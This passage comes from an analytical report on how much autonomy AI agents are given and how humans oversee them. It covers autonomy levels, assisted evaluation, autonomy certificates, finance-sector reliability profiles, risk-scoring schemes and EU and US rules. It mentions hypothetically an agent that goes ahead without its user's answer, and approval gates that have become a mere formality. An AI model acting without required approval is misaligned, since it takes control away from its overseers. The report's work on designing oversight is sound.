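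A single number can have the same effect. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) asks a human expert for help after a set number of failures. When the researchers raised that number, people took part less, although the underlying model was the same. The agent succeeded every time at the easier task of crafting a wooden sword with a limit of up to five failures. At the harder task of crafting a stone pickaxe, its success rate dropped sharply once the limit exceeded three. The developer could choose either limit for either task, but how much a high limit reduced success depended on how well the agent could cope alone.

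Instructions to the model are a weaker control than a rule in the surrounding software. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, wrote a prompt for each of the five roles and tested them in the beer distribution game, a classic supply-chain simulation. Agents ran a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer, and tried to keep down the cost of surplus stock and unfilled orders. In 240 runs, the researchers varied the prompt for one company at a time and kept the other three at the consultant level. They scored autonomy as

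autonomy score = w₁ × (tasks the agent created itself ÷ all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks with a consultation ÷ all tasks)

where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that created 9 of its 12 tasks and consulted the user on 3 would score 0.75.

The five prompts ranged from telling the agent to keep the user in charge at all times to telling it to work fully independently, and each company received all five equally often. Yet the scores clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83 and few low values. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that prompting may not fully control autonomy. The formula may also explain part of the clustering, because an agent gets credit for creating tasks even if it asks permission for all of them. If the agent in the example had consulted on all 12 tasks, it would still have scored 0.375.

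Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is "orthogonal to capability", meaning that the two vary independently. Their results are weak evidence for that. Higher autonomy scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the trends for the factory and wholesaler were not statistically significant. This suggests that the value of autonomy depends on a company's position in the supply chain. But they varied the prompts and not the model, so they did not test whether a more capable agent would behave more autonomously. Their simulated user also approved every request, so asking for advice could never improve a decision.

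The developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, but the middle levels are the hardest to impose by design because the agent needs particular skills to work at them. Software can enforce Level 1 by blocking every action until the user approves it, and Level 5 by giving the user no way to respond. But a Level 3 agent has to recognise when the user knows something useful, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, unless the user has listed them. Feng and colleagues leave both problems open. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.3-Codex left most of the gaps in its database tasks unresolved, which suggests that these problems are serious. Telling such a model to consult the user would probably not be enough to make it a good Level 3 agent.

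*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' separation of autonomy from agency. However, it finds no systematic account, in their work or the surrounding literature, of architectural methods for raising or lowering either one.

### Assisted evaluation

If developers choose an agent's level, an outsider needs a way to check which level they chose. Feng and colleagues propose assisted evaluation, in which an agent attempts a benchmark with a user standing by. The user can be a person or another AI system. The evaluator sets a success threshold, T, and proceeds as follows:

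1. The agent works alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is a Level 5 agent.
2. If it falls short, the user adds the kind of help typical of Level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions, and the agent tries again.
3. If it still falls short, the user also offers consultation, as at Level 3. Further rounds add collaboration and then direct operation by the user.
4. When the agent reaches T, the evaluator examines the record of the user's involvement and assigns the matching level.

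Take two hypothetical agents and a threshold of 0.80.

| Help available | Agent A's success | Agent B's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Approvals | 0.70 | Not needed |
| Approvals and consultation | 0.84 | Not needed |

Agent A passes only with consultation, so it is at Level 3. Agent B passes alone, so it is at Level 5. If the evaluator lowers T to 0.50, agent A also passes alone and moves up to Level 5, although its software and its users' controls are the same. If the evaluator raises T to 0.83, agent B no longer passes alone and needs a second round. Readers can therefore interpret a level from this test only if the evaluator also states T.

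An agent's level also depends on how the evaluator combines the tasks. Suppose agent B's 0.82 is the average of 0.95 on calendar tasks and 0.69 on invoices. The average is above the threshold, but Feng and colleagues require success on all the main tasks, and 0.69 is too low. Agent B would be at Level 5 for calendars and at a lower level for invoices.

A full evaluation of a Level 1 agent takes all five rounds. To shorten the process, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the agent's expected level, then reducing help if it succeeds and adding more if it fails. This works only if extra help never lowers the score. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with five degrees of human participation and found that more involvement can bring diminishing and sometimes negative returns. Suppose agent A scores 0.84 with consultation but only 0.77 with closer collaboration,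 because the user's edits introduce mistakes. An evaluator who starts with collaboration will see a failure, add more help and never discover that consultation was enough.

The result also depends on the helper. A knowledgeable consultant might raise agent A's score from 0.70 to 0.84. With a less knowledgeable one, the agent might reach only 0.76 and would then need a collaborator. Evaluators comparing two agents should therefore give both the same helper, or at least give the helpers the same instructions.

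Among later work, Wu and colleagues' benchmark is the most similar to assisted evaluation, but it compares outcomes and the quality of collaboration across settings instead of measuring the least help an agent needs to pass a threshold. Its five settings run from full automation at A1 to human-driven work at A5, the reverse of the numbering here.

Few tests examine the levels of autonomy between the extremes. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, surveyed evaluations of language models on data-science work and found that most tested either assistants that followed steps a human had defined or agents that worked entirely alone. A few gave the agent a simulated user. For data science, at least, few benchmarks measure how an agent performs with a consultant or an approver.

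### Designed and required involvement

Autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it depends on the developer's design. Assisted evaluation instead measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, so it does not measure autonomy in their sense. For example, Agent B's developer could make it request permission before every action, which would put it at Level 1 under Feng and colleagues' definition. In the first round of the test, with the permission requests switched off, it would still score 0.82 and be rated Level 5.

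The test can also place an agent below its designed level. If a developer released agent A to run without user input, it would be at Level 5 by design, even though it fails 45% of its tasks. The test would still put it at Level 3. A better model could move it to Level 5 on the test without any change to its design. Feng and colleagues say that capability benchmarks cannot establish autonomy, but their test repeats a capability benchmark with increasing amounts of help.

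Their wording is ambiguous in another way. They say an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests* to succeed, and Lassiter and Bent repeat this in their survey, but the procedure tests for the involvement the agent *needs*. An agent may badly need help and never ask for it, and a cautious agent may ask for permission it doesn't need.

One reply is to report designed and required involvement as separate quantities. Suppose the finance department deploys agent A with an approver. The record would read "designed Level 4, required Level 3 at T = 0.80". From this mismatch, the department would know to expect a success rate of about 0.70, and it could add consultation or accept the lower rate. If the department requires permission for everything agent B does, the record would read "designed Level 1, required Level 5". This gap shows that agent B does not need the supervision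 to reach the threshold, but the department may still want it because a wrong payment is expensive or because the law requires a named person to approve each payment.

Li and colleagues make a similar proposal for chemistry agents. They suggest reporting the gate rate and a loop-completion rate alongside an autonomy level. The loop-completion rate is the share of test runs in which the agent completes a given feedback loop, such as using one experiment's results to plan the next. Readers can then see differences in reliability or dependence on people between systems at the same level.

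The reply saves the design-choice view by limiting it to designed involvement, which is the developer's decision and which no benchmark result can overturn. Required involvement describes how well the agent performs with different amounts of help, so it belongs with the capability scores. A company that entered it on the oversight scale would record the agent's skill twice and leave out its own supervision policy.

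### Autonomy cases and certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that outsiders can rely on a developer's choice of level. A certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. It stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

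To obtain a certificate, the developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. An autonomy case resembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a given context. The third party could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. It runs its own private tests and then either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case.

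A change in the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a new tool that can alter a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. In the finance department, a new tool for editing suppliers' bank details would also invalidate it, since the agent could then take a consequential action that nobody tested. The developer must then apply again, though the third party can speed up the review of a minor change. A company that updates its prompts every week would need a clear rule for what counts as minor.

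Feng and colleagues suggest that assessors could use certificates to decide what to test most thoroughly, such as long-term planning in a Level 5 agent or decisions about when to consult in a Level 3 agent. They also suggest that developers could use certificates to choose which agents to combine. A system of only Level 1 agents would stall because each would be waiting for an operator, while Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit them. Certificates could also add detail to company safety thresholds, which now depend on what an agent can do alone.

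However, assisted evaluation cannot supply the main evidence for a certificate, because it finds the minimum help an agent needs, while a certificate sets an upper limit on what the agent will do. Suppose the developer of agent B wants a Level 3 certificate because the agent always consults its user before an important step. Assisted evaluation would place agent B at Level 5 without showing the third party whether it really consults its user. Agent A would get its Level 3 result even if, in use, it never consulted anyone and failed more often. A more direct test would withhold the user's answer and check whether the agent goes ahead anyway, but even that would not show whether users read what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its configuration indicates.

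No trial of assisted evaluation or autonomy certificates has turned up in the preprint literature as of October 2026, though a company or institute could have run one without releasing a preprint. Liu and colleagues use the five user roles to describe autonomy in their risk framework, but that does not test either proposal. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a different certificate, in which outside auditors would examine an agent's capabilities and a platform would keep checking the result against live data. The paper lists as unfinished a formal procedure for issuing, renewing and revoking certificates, and for deciding what an agent may do while its certificate is suspended.

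### Reading the design from the code

Designed involvement is a property of the software, so an assessor can look for it in the code without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agent systems. They inspected the code that connects the language model to its tools and users, and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

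Two of the attributes concern impact:

- *Actions* range from conversation only, through a fixed set of tools, to running any code the agent writes.
- *Environment* ranges from tight limits on internet access, memory and computing power to free access to the internet and the host computer.

The other three concern oversight:

- *Orchestration* describes whether the developer fixed the sequence of agent interactions, set a limit on them or left them open-ended.
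- *Human-in-the-loop* describes whether the agent always consults a user, consults one only about when to stop, or never does.
- *Observability* ranges from displays and explanations for users, through logs, to no record at all.

In this report's terms, impact is close to agency, and the human-in-the-loop attribute is close to the autonomy level. Much of the scoring depends on particular settings in the code. For example, an AutoGen system gets the lower autonomy score if its human_input_mode is "ALWAYS", the middle one if it is "TERMINATE" or a mixture of settings, and the higher one if it is "NEVER".

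Three researchers rated ten applications and then agreed on final scores. Eight applications got the highest score for actions, and seven for the human-in-the-loop attribute. The raters' overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. It was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do.

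The published scores contain some inconsistencies. The text says that no application scored low on observability, but the results table lists five at the lower autonomy score and none at the higher one. The text also says that the applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that involves a human and others that don't. The scoring rule puts such a mixture in the middle, but in the table GraphRAG has the lower autonomy score and Dream Team has the higher one. The method requires few resources and avoids the danger of running an unfamiliar agent, but someone should check its results before using them to compare products.

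Even with perfect scoring, code inspection cannot reveal behaviour that emerges only in use, or how an agent adapts to what its user says. The setting "ALWAYS" does not guarantee an approval gate, because AutoGen can continue after a delay if the developer has set an automatic reply. A person may also talk to one agent without seeing the many sub-agents working behind it. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and they conclude that the answer may depend on what those actions are. For similar reasons, Feng and colleagues accept code inspection only as a preliminary check and want evaluators to observe the agent working with a user as well.

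The demonstration also suggests that application developers often don't make the design choice themselves. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, including those for human oversight, though Composio repeatedly overrode the default that confines code to a protected container. In many of these products, AutoGen's developers decided how much a person would be involved, without knowing what the agent would be used for.

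## The view that risk should set the level of oversight

On the risk view, how closely people supervise an agent should depend on how much a mistake would harm the company using it. This is why the payment agent gets an approval gate and the reminder agent does not. However, the developer who chooses an agent's default supervision rarely knows how much harm a mistake would do to that company.

### What a review is worth

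Suppose an agent gets an action wrong with probability p, and an error that goes through costs L. Without a reviewer, the expected loss on each action is pL. A reviewer who catches a share q of the errors cuts that to p(1 − q)L, but each review costs r. The review pays for itself when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

pqL > r

The break-even loss is therefore r ÷ (pq). Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers catch 80% of its errors and a review takes $2 of staff time. The break-even loss is then $2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8), or $125. If a wrong reminder costs $5, reviewing each reminder prevents only 8 cents of expected loss, so it isn't worth $2. If a wrong payment costs $5,000, reviewing each payment prevents $80 of expected loss and is well worth the cost. The agent's skill affects the rule only through its error rate, p, which is the same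 in both cases. A lower error rate would raise the break-even loss for both.

The finance department can use the same calculation to choose the amount above which payments need approval. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, the threshold is $125. But a department that never looks at smaller payments will not notice if the error rate rises, so it should still check a sample of them.

The rule is too simple to use alone because it leaves out whether the company can undo an error and when the review takes place. If the bank can recover all but $100 of a misdirected $5,000 payment, the remaining loss is below the break-even point, and checking the ledger that evening may be enough. If the money cannot be recovered, only a check before the payment helps.

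If waiting for the review also costs d, the review is worth doing only when pqL > r + d. Suppose a supplier offers a $100 discount for immediate payment and the department misses it while waiting for a signature. The review now costs $102 and prevents $80 of loss, so the department would do better without it.

Averages also hide rare disasters. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $100, the same as a 2% chance of losing $5,000, so the rule gives both the same priority. But a company with $5 million in the bank could survive many $5,000 losses and could not survive a single $10 million loss.

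The rule also does not cover accountability. A company may need a named person to answer for a decision even when reviewing it costs more than the errors would.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

Financial firms use agents for tasks as different as drafting e-mails and blocking cards, so one level of supervision for the whole industry would suit few of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a standard record for each deployment. Mike Hsu, a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, wrote it with five colleagues, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors it.

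A Profile contains a single falsifiable claim that the agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, in a stated domain, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The claim covers the deployment rather than the product, because the same agent poses a different risk with live credentials than with read-only access in a test environment.

The draft has five autonomy tiers.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue | Example |
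|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person | Drafts one e-mail to a client |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person | Loan origination |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when it meets a listed hazard | The person, after a handoff | Trade surveillance |
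| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state, with a person notified afterwards | Card-fraud decisions |

A deployment gets the status U (unprofiled) if its owner has not specified its limits or its fallback. The reminder agent is not T4 just because nobody approves its e-mails. The company would also have to use software to block anything outside the agent's limits, and test what happens when the agent fails. Until then the agent is a U, which the draft treats as a problem to fix, a reason to suspend the agent or a risk that someone must formally accept. T4 therefore describes good engineering as well as light supervision, much as Level 4 does in the driving standard J3016.

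Tier numbers also do not match Feng and colleagues' levels. The payment agent, which needs a signature for every payment, is at T2 here but was closest to their Level 4 because its user is an approver. If companies reported only a number, "autonomy 2" and "autonomy 4" could describe the same arrangement.

The second part of the claim is the operational design domain, which covers the use, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance and expect an agent to notice when a request falls outside its domain. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to act on a margin call.

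The draft next sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading data is A1, drafting something for a person is A3, blocking a card is A8, moving funds is A9, and creating or delegating to other agents is A12. A Profile must list both the classes the agent may use and those it may not. Judged on actions alone, an agent that reads data with no supervision is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though access to sensitive data can change that.

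The last part is the control envelope, the set of safeguards around the agent. The draft's catalogue has 55 controls, including caps on the size and speed of transactions, expiring credentials, human approval gates, a log of every tool call and the ability to roll back a change.

For a deployment D, the scope of the claim is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited action classes, and C the control envelope. The finance department might fill it in like this:

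- T: T2.
- O: invoices in one currency from suppliers already in the ledger.
- A⁺: read, analyse, draft and move funds.
- A⁻: contact outsiders, change access rights and create other agents.
- C: approval of each payment, a bank credential limited to payments, and a full log.

The issued document adds the evidence and conditions:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with the source of each item. F is a set of floors, V covers how long the claim lasts and what cancels it, and I identifies the issuer, the deployment and the method.

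A floor is a pass-or-fail condition that a good average cannot offset. In a worked example, an agent sorts alerts about possible financial crime and drafts an account of each case. It fails if it invents a single fact in a draft or attempts a prohibited filing, even one the software would have blocked. In the finance department, if a floor prohibited attempts to change a supplier's bank details, an agent that tried once would fail even if it got 99% of its payments right.

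Changes that normally void a Profile include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and a new model or surrounding software that could alter the behaviour assessors tested. If the department started paying invoices in a second currency, it would need a new Profile. The Profiles in both worked examples also expire after a month even if nothing changes. Renewing them that often would be a heavy burden for a firm with hundreds of agents unless software produced most of the paperwork.

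Evidence comes at three levels: the institution's own statement (1), its own tests (2) and tests by a qualified independent assessor (3). Each part of the claim can have a different level, and the overall level is the lowest of these. If outside assessors verified the tier, domain and action classes but the bank only stated that its controls were in place, the Profile would be at Level 1. An average would be 2.5, which would hide the fact that the controls were untested.

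The four parts overlap, since an approval gate helps define T2 and is also one of the 55 controls. This does little harm because the Profile lists its parts without adding them up. More important for the risk view, the draft gives no formula for choosing a tier. Each institution decides with its regulators which tiers and actions it will accept, and the Profile records and tests the result. The draft contrasts this with a more prescriptive framework that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in July 2026, in which software checks an agent's authority and risk limits before each action.

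Nobody yet knows whether the vocabulary works. Hsu and colleagues' first test is whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, but they have not run it yet.

### Three financial agents at three tiers

The draft's examples show how much supervision can vary within finance. Its loan-origination agent pulls an applicant's credit record, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses for approval before each write to the bank's systems. The trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts by itself and records why, but escalates any alert that involves a restricted security or an unfamiliar pattern. In the card-fraud example, a model approves or declines each transaction within milliseconds, but only within pre-set rules.

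The sector is the same in all three, so it cannot explain the difference. Ease of reversal cannot explain it alone either. Entries in a bank's internal records are usually easier to correct than a declined card, which may already have prevented a purchase, yet the loan agent is supervised more closely.

Time and volume explain more of the difference. A loan application can wait a few minutes for human review, but a shopper at a till can't wait that long for a fraud decision, and the value of each decision is usually small. Suppose one fraud decision in 200 is wrong and each error costs $80. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would save 32 cents per decision, which is less than the cost of the review even before counting the delay. Trade surveillance falls between these two because the agent can sort the alerts so that people review the ones most likely to matter.

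Card transactions happen too fast for anyone to approve them in advance, but speed alone does not make the lack of approval acceptable. An agent that could move unlimited sums in milliseconds would be just as hard to supervise and far more dangerous. T4 is defensible for the bank because its pre-set rules limit the damage one bad decision can do. In the terms of the review rule, the bank reduces L in advance instead of paying a reviewer to catch errors.

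Finance agents therefore don't always need close supervision. The strict supervision in the Weights & Biases guide is reasonable, but it can also be reasonable to let a finance agent act without human approval at the time. Hsu and colleagues go further and argue that a well-built T4 deployment may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable human fallback.

These examples illustrate the tiers and are not measurements of real deployments. The card-fraud case is also an awkward guide to language-model agents. Few language models can respond within milliseconds, so it probably describes a conventional statistical model.

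Two examples that do similar work offer a better comparison for language-model agents. The trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts on its own. The financial-crime agent also investigates alerts and recommends what to do with them, but at T2 an analyst must approve every outcome. Both agents need to gather records, judge whether a pattern is suspicious and explain the judgement. A bank could plausibly use the same model for both and supervise one much more closely.

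### Risk scores that already contain the oversight

If an agent's risk score is used to set its level of oversight, the score should not depend on how much oversight the agent already has. Several published schemes break this rule in different ways.

Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, place each use of a language model on a grid with four levels of autonomy (assisted, guided, supervised and fully automated) and three levels of impact, from low to high. Each combination gives one of four risk levels. In their first example, a language model checks engineering requirements for clarity and consistency and suggests rewording. The engineer must approve every change, so the autonomy level is "guided". A bad requirement can spoil later work, so the impact is medium, and the resulting risk level is low.

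Their second example is an agent that tells people with little legal training whether a law applies to their situation. Nobody checks the answer and a mistake could put the company in breach of the law, so the agent is fully automated, high-impact and high-risk. Otten and colleagues suggest that the company may need to bring back human oversight, such as a check by a legal expert. That is good advice, and the choice of reviewer matters because the users cannot judge the answer. Asking them to approve it would catch almost no mistakes. A lawyer would catch more, although hiring one would add to the company's costs.

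But if a lawyer does check each answer, the tool is no longer fully automated, and its place on the grid changes. The risk level therefore depends on how much oversight the tool has, and is also used to recommend how much it should have. A manager who sees only the new, lower risk level might conclude that the tool no longer needs a lawyer, even though the lawyer's checks are why the level fell.

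The grid also leaves out exposure, which is how often and how widely people use the tool. Exposure is the third factor in industrial safety standards, alongside severity and controllability, which Otten and colleagues relate to impact and autonomy. Without it, a requirements checker with five users gets the same rating as one with 5,000.

Multiplying the scales makes the problem worse. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for a bank's inventory of agents:

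R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × 𝒯

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is the "degree of autonomy", from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (no person reviews individual actions). 𝒯 is a score for the agent's tools. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5, up to a total of 20. The highest possible R is 38. Agents at 28.5 or above are in the highest-risk tier, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest.

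The cap on tools keeps an agent from scoring high just because it has many read-only tools. One agent in the simulated inventory has 60 of them. Simple addition would have given it a score of 32, near the top of the list, but the formula gives it 9.2.

The product I × A is less successful, because very different agents can have the same one. An agent with impact 10 and full approval gets 10, and so does an agent with impact 2 and no review. The definition of impact adds to the trouble. An impact of 10 means direct access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", whereas a score of 5 describes recommendations to a human decision-maker. Supervision therefore affects both I and A. Hypothetical scores for the two familiar agents show the effect:

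| Agent | I | A | 𝒯 | R | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent, every payment approved | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5.4 | Lowest |
| Payment agent, no human review | 10 | 5 | 6 | 32.4 | Highest |
| Reminder agent, no human review | 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 8.2 | Lowest |

Removing the approval gate multiplies I × A by ten, although A rises only fivefold. With the gate in place, the payment agent scores lower than the reminder agent. Even if an assessor kept the payment agent's impact at 10 and gave it the maximum score for tools, it would score only 14 and stay in the lowest tier.

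A low score may be a fair estimate of the risk that remains after supervision. The problem is that Narayanan and Nagaraj also use it to decide how thoroughly to test an agent. Agents in the lowest tier need only checks on the distribution of their outputs before release, while those in the highest face hostile instructions and tests of the limits on every tool setting. A bank following the scheme would give its payment agent the lightest tests because people approve the payments. If those people stopped paying attention, the bank would be relying on an agent that had not been thoroughly tested.

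Their simulation could not show this, because none of its 17 agents combines high impact with close supervision. The agents with impact scores of 9 or 10 have autonomy scores of 4 or 5, and those with impact scores of 2 or 3 have autonomy scores of 1 or 2. The risk view recommends the reverse, with less autonomy for agents that have more impact.

Instead of multiplying scores, ARC, the framework from Liu and colleagues, puts an agent in the high-risk tier if it gets the top score of 3 on any of twelve dimensions. The reasoning is that no number of harmless features should cancel out a dangerous one. Autonomy counts twice, first as one of the twelve dimensions and again through the five user roles, where an agent whose user is only an observer is automatically high-risk.

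The framework also averages the twelve scores, supposedly to separate low from medium risk, but the average never changes the result. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, which makes its average 1. A single 2 is enough for medium risk whatever the average.

Under these rules, the reminder agent is high-risk because nobody supervises it. The payment agent is also high-risk if the assessor gives it a 3 for action authority, and its approval gate does not lower that rating. The company would have to apply the most rigorous controls to both, such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and perhaps seek the board's approval. If a scheme treats the absence of oversight as a danger in itself, assessors cannot use it to identify agents that are safe to leave unsupervised.

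ARC's illustrations also rank agents in a surprising order. Of seven typical profiles, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. A decision-support system that only advises people is high-risk because some such systems, including clinical ones, use regulated data. An agent that makes purchases and payments is medium-risk only because Liu and colleagues score its action authority at 1. Full transaction authority scores 3 in their own rubric, which would have made the payment agent high-risk too.

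A weighted average has the opposite weakness. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each *action* from 0 to 100 by combining several dimensions of risk. In its sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead below 30, other safeguards apply from 30 to 60, and a person decides above 60. Suppose an action has five equally weighted dimensions and scores 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 for the other four. Its score is 100 × 1.4 ÷ 5, or 28, so an irreversible action goes through without review. *AURA* also calculates how concentrated the risk is, which would be 72 out of 100 here, and recommends a targeted review when a low total hides a few high scores. A company that automated only the sample thresholds would miss that warning.

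Scoring actions has a clear advantage over scoring agents, because the finance department could let the same agent pay a $40 invoice by itself and send a $40,000 one to a person for approval. But autonomy is one of the dimensions in AURA's example of an agent that fills in web forms, so even a score for an action partly reflects the supervision it is supposed to determine.

A company can avoid this circularity by scoring an agent twice. It would first estimate the harm the agent could do without supervision, then choose the supervision, then estimate the remaining risk. For the payment agent in the table, it would record 32.4 without review and 5.4 with it. The company would use the higher figure to decide how thoroughly to test the agent, and the 27-point gap to measure how much it depends on its reviewers.

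### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act takes a risk-based approach to oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what people use a system for. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended to 27 July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

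The article has no formula for combining those three factors and no scale for autonomy, so two companies could assess the same agent differently and both claim to comply. The wording also links more autonomy to more oversight. Even if autonomy simply means less human involvement, this link makes sense if the oversight measures include controls that people seldom use. An agent that works for hours without approval may need better monitoring and a more dependable stop button than one that pauses at every step.

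Article 14 mostly requires that the people overseeing a system be able, as appropriate to the case, to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The article does not require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The overseers must be natural persons, so another AI system cannot fill the role, though it could count as a "user" in Feng and colleagues' scheme.

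Under the Act, the company that supplies the system shares responsibility for oversight with the company that uses it. The supplier must either build in the oversight measures or identify those that the company using the system should carry out. A default setting in the software is therefore only one part of how the Act provides for oversight.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems built into products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. National Law Review reports that the 2027 date covers credit assessment and the 2028 date covers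 medical devices. A loan agent that assesses applicants could therefore fall under Article 14 at the end of 2027, while an agent that sends meeting reminders probably never will.

US banking guidance currently sets no equivalent standard for agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, with *SR 26-2*, its revised guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the passage that calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance.

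According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. Of the earlier examples, a large bank's statistical model for card fraud would probably come under the guidance, but the fixed rules that limit it and a loan agent built on a language model would not. ARC's treatment of payment agents is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of agents. Liu and colleagues argue that these agents should be at least medium-risk partly because of the guidance, SR 26-2, although they note elsewhere that it does not cover agentic AI.

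Banks must still manage the risks of their agents under their general duties. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as KPMG explains. The agencies also plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). For now, SR 26-2 does not specify whether a US bank's loan agent needs a person at every step.

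## The view that autonomy is a measure of capability

Some researchers measure an agent's autonomy by testing the hardest work it can finish without help, regardless of how its owner has set it up. If they are right, one scale is enough, and a separate oversight score measures only how cautious the owner is.

The best argument for this view is that an agent's capability limits how much it can usefully do without oversight. If a finance department removed every approval from an agent that fails 45% of its tasks, employees would spend their time tracing bad payments until the department restored the approvals.

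Unaided tests are also easier to repeat, because the result of an assisted evaluation depends on who is helping. A second laboratory can run the same agent unaided on the same tasks and expect roughly the same success rate. An owner can switch off an approval gate in a minute, so today's settings don't reliably predict what the agent will do next month, or after someone steals it. Its unaided score changes only when someone changes the model, its tools or the test.

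### The most complex task an agent can finish

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) define autonomy as the highest task complexity at which an agent still succeeds often enough without human help. They think the usual question of whether an agent automates a job or only assists with it has no general answer, because the answer depends on how much of the job a person hands over. An agent might write a sorting algorithm by itself but only help prepare a lecture on algorithms.

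They group tasks by complexity, k, and calculate the success rate at each level:

SR(k) = tasks completed at complexity k ÷ all tasks at complexity k

The user then sets a required success rate, H, and the agent's autonomy is the highest level that meets it:

autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

Here are some invented results for one agent.

| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
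| Success rate | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

With H at 0.80, its autonomy level is 4. A user who needs 0.90 would rate it 2, and one who accepts 0.50 would rate it 6. As with assisted evaluation, the level can't be interpreted unless the evaluator also states the threshold.

Wang and colleagues measure complexity using logs of agents working on existing benchmarks. They group low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into small steps with a purpose, then group those into larger steps. A task's complexity is the number of small steps it contains. For example, editing a slide's design has a complexity of 2 if it consists of changing the title font and switching the colour theme.

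They prefer this to timing people, because the time a task takes also depends on who does it. They also avoid counting raw actions, since one agent may need ten clicks where another needs a single command. But the steps still come from the agents' own logs, so an agent that takes a roundabout route could make an easy task look complex. Some of their examples are in a surprising order, with writing functions to load and prepare three datasets at level 4 and trying to find instructions in a software project's README file at level 8.

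They checked the ordering by asking a language model to compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels. It judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. That supports the scale as a rough guide, but a difference of one level between two agents is weak evidence that one can handle harder work.

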